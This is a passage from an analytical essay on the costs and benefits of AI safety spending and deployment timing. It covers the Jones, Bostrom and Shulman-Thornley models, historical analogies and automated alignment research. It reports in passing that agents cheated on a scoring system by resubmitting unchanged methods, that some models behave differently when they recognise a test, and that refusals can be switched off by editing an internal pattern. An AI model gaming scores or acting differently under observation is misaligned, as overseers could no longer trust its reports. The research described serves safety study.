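The $100,000 would buy complete safety, which nobody is selling. Jones therefore built a model in which spending removes only part of the risk. A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*.

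Here *u*(*c*) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consumption now, and δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces it slightly because it comes later. Jones links spending to risk with the function

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e⁻ᵅˣ,

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly money removes it. Each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before.

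Jones chose a central value for each assumption, then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn evenly from a range.

| Assumption | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
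| Years until the danger arises | 10 | 5–20 |

Jones finds that, with the central values, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. In the simulations the average is 8.1 per cent, and spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in 65 per cent of runs. These figures exclude future generations. If people also care about one later generation as large as the present one, the 65 per cent rises to 84 per cent.

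The best budget is zero in 33 per cent of the runs, where the danger is small or spending does little to reduce it. Starting from the central values, Jones also gets zero if he cuts either the share of risk that can be removed or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth, or if he sets the risk at 0.1 per cent. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, therefore overstates the result when it reports that spending 1 per cent was justified in "almost every scenario".

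Jones's best budget falls between zero and 1 per cent of GDP in fewer than 2 per cent of runs. This all-or-nothing pattern comes from the risk function, in which the first million dollars is hardly more effective per dollar than the next billion. Real safety work probably includes some very cheap and useful steps, such as checking whether a test machine can reach the internet. A country could sensibly pay for these even where the model's best budget is zero.

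### A problem with the headline figures

The large budgets are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting arithmetic. With his central values, spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000.

The table shows how far each budget would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself, counting only American lives and ignoring discounting.

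| Yearly budget, for ten years | Total cost per American | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| A third of 1% of GDP | $2,800 | 0.03 percentage points |
| 1% of GDP | $8,500 | 0.09 percentage points |
| 15.8% of GDP | $134,000 | 1.3 percentage points |

The last budget would have to remove more risk than there is, but in the model it removes a third of a percentage point. This discrepancy appears to come from a confusion of units. Jones calculates that people would pay 60 per cent of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk, but his formula for the best budget treats this as a share they could pay every year for ten years.

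If the cost of all ten years is counted in full, the best budget under the central values is zero, and the risk would have to reach about 2.5 per cent before any spending was worthwhile. By a rough calculation, spending would be worthwhile in only about one simulation in six, compared with two in three in Jones's results. Higher risks, more effective spending or concern for future generations would each raise that share.

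The case for spending 1 per cent of GDP therefore rests on the single judgement that the money could remove about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. Someone could reasonably believe this, but the model provides no evidence for it. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. That budget would have to remove about a thirty-fifth of the same risk.

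### What the world spends now

Actual spending is far below any of these budgets. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimates that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI, as reported by DT Next. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. That is about 3,000 times McAleese's estimate.

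McAleese used grant databases, which probably miss much of what companies spend on their own staff and computing. For example, OpenAI's search through its old records, at more than $500,000 a day, would cost over $180 million a year. But even ten times McAleese's estimate would be a tiny fraction of Jones's figures.

The AI safety field could not absorb $310 billion quickly, and Jones doesn't say what the money would buy. But the "spending" in his Covid comparison was lost output, and his slides list slowing down as one possible strategy. A country could forgo much of that sum by delaying profitable AI systems, without needing thousands of times as many safety researchers.

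### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use a similar method and reach a smaller budget. They calculate that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next decade in a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They base this on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war.

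They then propose a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years, which they expect to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each of the 330 million Americans would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at only $7 million gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

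Most of the package concerns pandemics, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of it, so the favourable total is little evidence about AI alone. But by the same conservative method, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That claim is much easier to defend than the one Jones needs.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the case doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that ensuring a good long-term future for humanity is especially important. Some longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of people from living. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would never accept this.

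Shulman and Thornley would stop adding precautions when the next one costs more than present citizens gain from it. They would pay for safety research, but not for very expensive measures such as a network of underground colonies to rebuild civilisation. They would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. If each American gave $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. They think these limits would sacrifice little safety, because the cheapest precautions provide most of the reduction in risk.

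Their weak point is the 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of catastrophe. They support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim clear but leaves it an assumption.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth

A country can choose how soon to use powerful AI as well as how much to spend on safety. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what chance of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer (the curvature of utility).

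In the slides, Jones reports that people with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than this, they would accept 2 per cent or less. His reasoning is that rich people gain less from more goods, such as a fourth flat-screen television, than from extra years in which to enjoy what they have.

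A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 4.5 times what a person consumes in it, which is roughly what valuing a 40-year-old's life at $10 million implies. Suppose also that AI will either kill everyone at once or permanently raise consumption. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking, where γ measures the curvature of the utility function and γ = 1 means utility is logarithmic.

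| Consumption if AI goes well | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66% higher | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 10 times higher | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| 100 times higher | 51% | 18% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 18% | 10% |

A large enough fortune justifies almost any gamble if utility is logarithmic, but with γ = 2 utility approaches a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth cannot justify a risk above 18 per cent. Jones's cut-offs are lower still, partly because the gains in his model take years to build up.

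Jones finds that even people with γ = 3 would accept a 25 per cent risk if AI also halved death rates. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumer goods do, and because people care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI. Houlden (2024), extending *The AI Dilemma*, finds that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

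### Waiting in order to learn

In Jones's thought experiment, people decide once. Daron Acemoglu, who made the low productivity estimate, and Todd Lensman studied a gradual choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). The technology in their model could raise productivity across many industries but might also do great damage. They find that society should usually adopt it slowly at first, then faster as it learns about the danger. As Jones notes, delaying can be best if the damage is irreversible.

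Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years but has a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent damage of 200. Adopting it at once is worth 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60. If waiting a year reveals whether it is dangerous, society loses a year of benefits but can adopt the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.

Now suppose society could withdraw the technology after a year, limiting the damage to 20. Adopting at once would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 − 20) = 78, so there would be no reason to wait. Delay is valuable in the original example because a mistake would be permanent.

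Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology can call for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. This conflicts with the common argument that a country should hurry to adopt AI because it is improving quickly.

But waiting helps only if it produces evidence. Developers found many of the failures of 2026 by running agents, and they would have learned less in a year when nobody ran any. This is an argument for introducing systems slowly and watching them closely rather than stopping completely, at least where people could still contain the damage.

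### When delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about AI, centres his argument on the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI might prevent most of these deaths. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. His analysis considers only people alive now.

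Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If it would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

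The better question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Bostrom weighs the fall in risk from each year of waiting against the deaths during that year. The best waiting times below come from his tables, with and without a 3 per cent annual discount on future years of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20%, no discount | Starting risk 20%, 3% discount | Starting risk 50%, no discount | Starting risk 50%, 3% discount |
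|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Without discounting, people should launch immediately if research makes little progress, since waiting gains them almost nothing. If research makes rapid progress, they need to wait only a few years. Discounting gives less weight to centuries of extra life, so when the risk is high, the best choice can change from launching immediately to waiting decades or never launching.

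Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself. He favours moving quickly until then. He warns that an early or badly designed pause could drive work into secret or military programmes, or leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters more.

That plan works only if the developer can still contain the system while studying it and is willing to stop when deployment would be most profitable. AISI and OpenAI had trouble containing much weaker agents in 2026, so the period Bostrom wants to use for testing could itself be dangerous.

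In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one reader expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed, even though Bostrom says it supports no particular policy. A reply defended examining one moral view at a time without claiming that the view is correct overall.

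Bostrom's tables leave out future generations, which greatly affects how long a delay they support. A ten-year delay would deprive many living people of their chance of a very long life, but people born centuries later would lose almost nothing. Anyone who gives those later generations much weight will therefore favor waiting longer than the tables suggest.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent when deploying AGI, and that selfish developers would accept a higher one. Better safety techniques might therefore lead a reckless developer to launch sooner, so safety work could fail to reduce the overall danger.

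### When the worst case takes over the sum

All these calculations give finite answers because they limit how bad the worst outcome can be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that without such a limit, the answer can be infinite. His result, known as the dismal theorem, concerns fat tails, where the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

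Suppose γ = 2, so an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth. A 1 in 100 chance of such a fall adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall to a hundredth adds 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall to a thousandth adds 100. If the pattern continues, the sum grows without limit, and people should be willing to give up almost everything today to protect the future. If each step were instead a thousand times less likely than the last, the additions would shrink and the sum would be finite.

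Weitzman argued that fat tails come from ignorance. With few observations of extreme events, nobody can rule out that the world is far more variable than it has looked. The same is true of superhuman AI, which nobody has observed.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of ruin, but real people accept small risks of death for minor benefits, as when they drive to the shops.

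Nordhaus's reply works for Jones's model, which caps the loss from a death at $10 million. But the result then depends heavily on the cap. Even without the confusion of units, a budget that must cut the risk by 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile when a life is valued at $10 million would need to cut it by only 0.03 points if concern for later generations tripled that value. Weitzman's theorem is a good reason to check what limit each author has set, though it doesn't show that AI safety is worth any price.

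### How the answers change if the assumptions do

Each author had to choose a level of danger. Jones used 1 per cent over about a decade, which he considered cautious compared with surveys of AI researchers, whose median answers were 5 to 10 per cent. But the survey questions either covered the next hundred years or set no deadline, and they included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The average risk also depends on how an author weights the possible values. Jones gave every value from 0 to 2 per cent equal weight, so his average is 1 per cent. Giving equal weight to each tenfold range between 0.001 and 2 per cent would produce an average of about 0.26 per cent.

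There is even less evidence on how much safety work reduces risk. Jones assumes a smooth curve, Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points, and Bostrom assumes a steady yearly fall in risk. Nobody has measured any of these effects. Some experiments reduce rule-breaking in tests, but researchers don't yet know how a lower rate in tests affects the chance of extinction. The smaller budgets are easier to defend mainly because safety work doesn't have to reduce risk as much to justify them.

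If AI brings only modest gains, there is almost no case for hurrying. A productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, which is Acemoglu's estimate, would justify an extinction risk of only about 1 in 700, whatever the curvature of the utility function. If superintelligence added one year to people's lives instead of centuries, Bostrom's first calculation would allow a risk of 2.4 per cent instead of 97 per cent. For the same one-year gain, with a starting risk of 5 per cent that fell by a tenth each year, his undiscounted timing formula would give an optimal wait of about 22 years instead of an immediate launch.

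The case for safety spending depends on whether AI's danger shrinks along with its gains. If AI plateaus and cannot cause a catastrophe, the best safety budget in Jones's model is zero. Extinction is the only harm in the model, so this result leaves out any benefit from preventing smaller failures.

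## Whether preparing early has paid off

People have prepared early for other dangers, and the costs and results of some of that work have been measured, unlike those of AI safety work. AI safety research also has its own record, which goes back more than a decade.

### The search for asteroids

In 1998, NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, big enough to cause worldwide damage. For about a decade it spent only a few million dollars a year on the search. Astronomers have now found roughly 95 per cent of these asteroids, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5 per cent could still hit unexpectedly, so the estimated chance of such an impact this century is about a twentieth of what it was.

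Although the search deflected no asteroids, it saved governments the cost of unnecessary defences by showing that the danger was smaller than people had reason to fear.

A smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, briefly looked as if it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives its width as 130 to 300 feet, and Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat* says an impact would have caused significant local damage. NASA's estimate of the probability of impact rose from 1.2 per cent to 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.28 per cent two days later (BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero*, 2025). The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent and halved the next day, after observations with a large telescope in Chile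 (ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*). By 24 February the probability was 0.004 per cent (the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification*, 2025).

Michigan Public (2025) reports that Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for tracking near-Earth objects, had predicted this pattern earlier in the month. If the places where an asteroid could be on the day of a possible impact form a line 100 Earth-widths long, and the Earth is somewhere on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 25 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 4 per cent. The next observations will probably shorten the line enough to exclude the Earth, and the chance then drops to almost zero.

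The median estimate of AI catastrophe in the AI Impacts surveys has risen too. A rise in the asteroid estimate was little guide to the final answer, but astronomers knew that further observations would settle the question. Nobody knows which observation would do that for AI. An asteroid also obeys well-understood physics and follows the same path whether or not anyone is watching, while some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Testing models is still a small burden compared with restricting them, and in that respect it resembles the asteroid search.

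### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, a problem known as Y2K. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion preparing for it, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Only minor problems occurred when the date came, and people have argued since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

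Thomas (2017), a software engineer who helped Heathrow Airport prepare for Y2K, gives reasons to think the danger was real. A failure rate of about 15 per cent was typical in manufacturing, and Heathrow told him it would have to close if its lifts stopped working. In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) compared the spending to fire insurance. He blamed the media for stories of falling planes and said the real risk was dull failures in business systems, many of which did happen.

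In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent on Y2K was unproductive or at least misdirected. Critics of the spending point out that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little and came through safely. But software companies distributed their corrections worldwide, so those who had not prepared benefited from other people's work. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission raised another objection, that countries such as Russia and Vietnam depended much less on computers (Barton, New Zealand Herald).

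These replies weaken the comparison between countries, but they don't show that every repair was worthwhile. Barton also reports an estimate by the research company IDC that exaggerated fears cost $70 billion, about a quarter of the $300 billion total and far less than the share Quiggin thought was wasted. The first repairs to an airport or a bank could have been an excellent investment even if the last ones to a small shop were not. In a later article, *Y2K*, Quiggin notes that an official American review called the programme a success but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever failed. The Australian Senate's review of the results of that country's $12 billion in spending was only five pages long.

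AI safety could end in the same argument. If developers fix dangerous faults and no disaster follows, some people will conclude there was never any danger. Recording the faults that testers find, and what those faults would have done, would make the argument easier to settle.

However, the Y2K danger was much easier to measure in advance than the danger from advanced AI. Engineers knew what the fault was and when it would matter, and they could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke. Nobody can run a similar test on the AI systems of 2035. Some Y2K failures, such as wrong dates on invoices, could also be fixed after they happened, but a permanent loss of control could not.

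### Closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and several reactors melted down. Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012. Germany closed eight of its 17 in 2011 and decided to close the rest by 2022. Both governments were trying to prevent a rare disaster, and economists have since tried to estimate what the shutdowns cost.

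After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japanese power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28 per cent of the population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the death rate were the same elsewhere. The evacuation after the accident caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and one projection adds 130 from radiation. Replacing the lost power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 per cent of GDP.

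He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimated a much higher toll of nearly 7,710 early deaths a year. They studied the government's campaigns to save electricity as well as the higher prices, and found that most of the harm came on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. But Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, found that heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent in the 15 prefectures that cut their electricity use most. The earthquake and tsunami had also damaged non-nuclear power stations, so some of the shortage would have happened even if every undamaged reactor had kept running. The evidence that the shutdown killed people is therefore more consistent for winter than for summer, although the largest estimate consists mostly of summer deaths.

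*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly records to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, at a cost of $12 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution accounted for more than 70 per cent of this cost. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) puts these deaths at 1,100 a year. The version published under the same title (Jarvis, 2022) lowers the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

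Defenders of the closures object that coal did not make a comeback. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *German Coal Conundrum* argues that new renewable power more than made up for the lost reactors. Renewables grew from 17 per cent of German electricity in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2020, according to Austria's climate ministry, BMK (2021). Even if the Foundation is right, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead if the reactors had stayed open, and fewer people would have breathed coal smoke.

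On a rough calculation that puts the cost of a major accident at €500 billion, the closures would justify their cost of €3 billion a year only if the closed reactors would together have had at least a 0.6 per cent chance of such an accident each year. The world's reactors have had two accidents of the highest severity in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by 2017 would together have had a 0.1 per cent chance a year.

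Superhuman AI has no such operating record, so nobody can do that calculation for it. The nuclear closures are a warning about restriction in particular, because when people give up a useful technology they replace it with something else, which can be dangerous too. With AI, part of the loss might be medicines that nobody invents, which would be much harder to count than deaths from coal smoke. At Fukushima, better protection for the cooling system's power supply might have prevented the meltdowns, and it would have been cheaper than closing reactors.

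### Ord's advice on timing

These cases concern known kinds of danger. In July 2014, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* examined which work should come first. His main reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", meaning that people see a distant danger poorly and so may study the wrong problem, or solve one that other researchers would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

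Other work gains from an early start. The sooner a field corrects a wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. People trained early can use their skills for longer, and an hour spent bringing people into the field could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord therefore recommended that people spend the next decade mainly on setting direction and building skills, influence and the number of people in the field, and leave most of the specific research until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the danger was credible or help attract other scientists.

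When he wrote, the median estimate in a survey of experts was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he set aside has now passed, and developers can examine failures in real agents. By his reasoning, more of the effort should now go into specific problems.

### What carried over from early research

Learning from human feedback is the clearest success. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two short clips of its movements and asking which looked better. They trained a second program to predict the person's choices and used its predictions to score the figure's attempts. About 900 judgements were enough. Companies later applied the method to language models, using far more data. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2-Chat with more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

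Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. Much of the early work was on programs that recognise images, but the research has since extended to language models. In 2024, researchers found that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single pattern in its internal activity. Developers can now edit that pattern to make a model harder to trick, but other people can use the same discovery to switch the refusals off. Researchers still can't understand a large model well enough to certify that it is safe.

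Capability testing has become routine, as the work of METR and AISI shows. It could make little progress before there were capable systems to test, which fits Ord's argument about waiting for details.

Other early work has been used much less. During the 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked largely on mathematical theories of idealised agents pursuing an explicit goal. Current language models have no goal written down in that form, and their developers rarely use the theories. In 2024 the institute shifted its focus from technical research to public advocacy. The mathematics might still help with future systems, but so far it looks like the wasted effort Ord feared.

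The record only partly supports him. Research on learning from human feedback was specific, and it proved useful even though it began years before the chatbots that made it famous. But its inventors were already working with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which are closely related to today's systems. Researchers developing theories of idealised agents had no such system to study. The similarity between the systems studied and later ones may therefore matter more than how early the work starts. This conclusion is tentative because people remember the successes and nobody has counted the projects that led nowhere.

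### Safety research that made AI more useful

Training on human feedback also helped turn language models into products. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year it used the method in ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment and competition. Critics argue that safety researchers brought dangerous systems closer by developing the method.

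Such research could make *q*, the chance of catastrophe with the work, higher than *p*, the chance without it. Suppose a technique lowers the chance from 5 to 4 per cent but makes dangerous systems arrive two years sooner. If other preparations would have lowered the chance by half a percentage point in each of those years, losing that time cancels the gain.

Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has replied that companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, so the research sped up AI development only slightly. This is plausible, because companies already had a commercial motive. But if they would have developed something similar anyway, safety researchers can also claim less credit, because their early work made AI only slightly safer. Work on finding faults or keeping agents within their permissions is less open to the criticism that it speeds up AI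 development than work that makes models better at following instructions, though more reliable agents will also sell better.

### Leaving the work to AI

Ord mentioned that later researchers might solve the same problems more easily with better tools. Those tools may now include AI researchers, which would make the case for waiting much stronger. If an AI system will soon be able to do a year of human safety research in a day, there seems little point in paying people to do it slowly now.

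In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much of the work current AI can do. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and seeking power. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. They were not allowed to use the test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

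Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods selected from the top scorers kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

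For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years of work on AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison is not direct, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would have been about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The result still shows that agents can search through many possible remedies cheaply.

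In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Training on this data brought the early version's score on the ten failures to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The trial is a small example of the larger plan for each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

The agents also relied on earlier work by human researchers. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from one experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they ran each version only once. Human researchers had also built most of the tests. Such agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and they needed several tests for each failure because methods tuned to a single test did not work well elsewhere.

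Three months earlier, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at AISI, had argued that the larger plan could go badly wrong because AI could produce a convincing but false case for a new system's safety, even without trying to deceive anyone. A program can check whether code runs, but someone also has to judge whether an AI that behaves well in a test will behave well later, and people often get this wrong. Training an AI to win their approval would remove only the mistakes they notice.

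More evidence may not help if it all shares a weakness. Suppose five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If copies of the same AI run all five and share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a wrong answer about AI safety could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

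Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A person can easily understand that kind of cheating. Together, the two papers suggest leaving more of the search for remedies to AI while people work on better ways of checking the results. People will need those checks before they can rely on automated researchers, so they can't put off that work until such researchers arrive.

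### What takes time to prepare

Waiting for more evidence about asteroid 2024 YR4 could have left little time to deflect it. NASA expected the asteroid to be too faint to observe from after April 2025 until about June 2028. If the odds of impact had still been 3 per cent when it faded, a space agency that waited for more evidence would have had four and a half years before the possible impact to design, launch and complete a deflection mission.

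Some research is slow because each step depends on the last. Ord compared this to building a skyscraper, where one storey has to be finished before the next is started. He was unsure how much this dependence mattered, and noted that examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. This is a good reason to start before the final year, but only a weak one for starting decades early.

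Automation may not remove these delays. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took a week instead of half an hour, five agents would need 30 weeks to try 150 methods. If every trial had to build on the one before, the work would take almost three years. Meanwhile, companies could keep improving capability, where results often come faster.

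It also takes years to train experienced people, including the government staff who would have to judge a company's evidence. Records are even harder to produce quickly, because a developer that wants to know in 2030 whether its agents break rules less often than they did in 2026 needs to have counted the violations in 2026. But it can rent computers and run thousands of agents at short notice, so it loses least by postponing the experiments that agents can already do well.

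## Policies proposed and tried under uncertainty

A government can start training staff and keeping records without deciding how dangerous AI will become. Policy writers disagree about what else it should do. Some would wait for better evidence, and others would ban superhuman AI until scientists agree that people could control it. The table compares five proposals in two scenarios, one where AI progress plateaus and one where AI becomes superhuman.

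| Proposal | What it costs if AI plateaus | What it buys if superhuman AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for evidence | Almost nothing | Little, unless the evidence comes early enough to act on |
| Make society more resilient | Modest sums, much of them useful anyway | Less damage from failures that people can contain, though open models could make control harder |
| Build the state's capacity | Public money, partly wasted | Informed officials, who may still lack the power to intervene |
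| Set triggers | Regular testing | Safeguards or a halt, if the tests work and developers comply |
| Prohibit until shown to be safe | Little if the ban stops only superhuman AI, a lot if it stops ordinary research | The most protection, if every capable country complies |

A government could combine the first four, and most of their supporters favour more than one.

### Waiting for evidence

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for waiting in *How I Approach AI Policy* because regulation is hard to undo and locks in its writers' assumptions. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Ball suspected that AI would soon create new biological and cyber risks, but he opposed the bill because he was unsure when and how. He said publicly that he would change his mind if models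 could reflect on their reasoning, catch mistakes and backtrack. Within weeks of the release of OpenAI's o1, he decided it met this test, and he later supported a successor bill, SB 53.

Ball's approach is more useful than an open-ended call for more research, because he said in advance what evidence would be enough. But waiting can be risky even when the evidence arrives quickly. OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. At the rate METR measured from 2024, time horizons grow about seventeenfold in a year.

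The delay also avoided a mistake in SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that this limit would have been obsolete within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time.

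### The dispute over standards of evidence

Newsom defended his veto by saying that AI regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors took a similar position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. They also called for a plan matching policies to different conditions, and for research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines.

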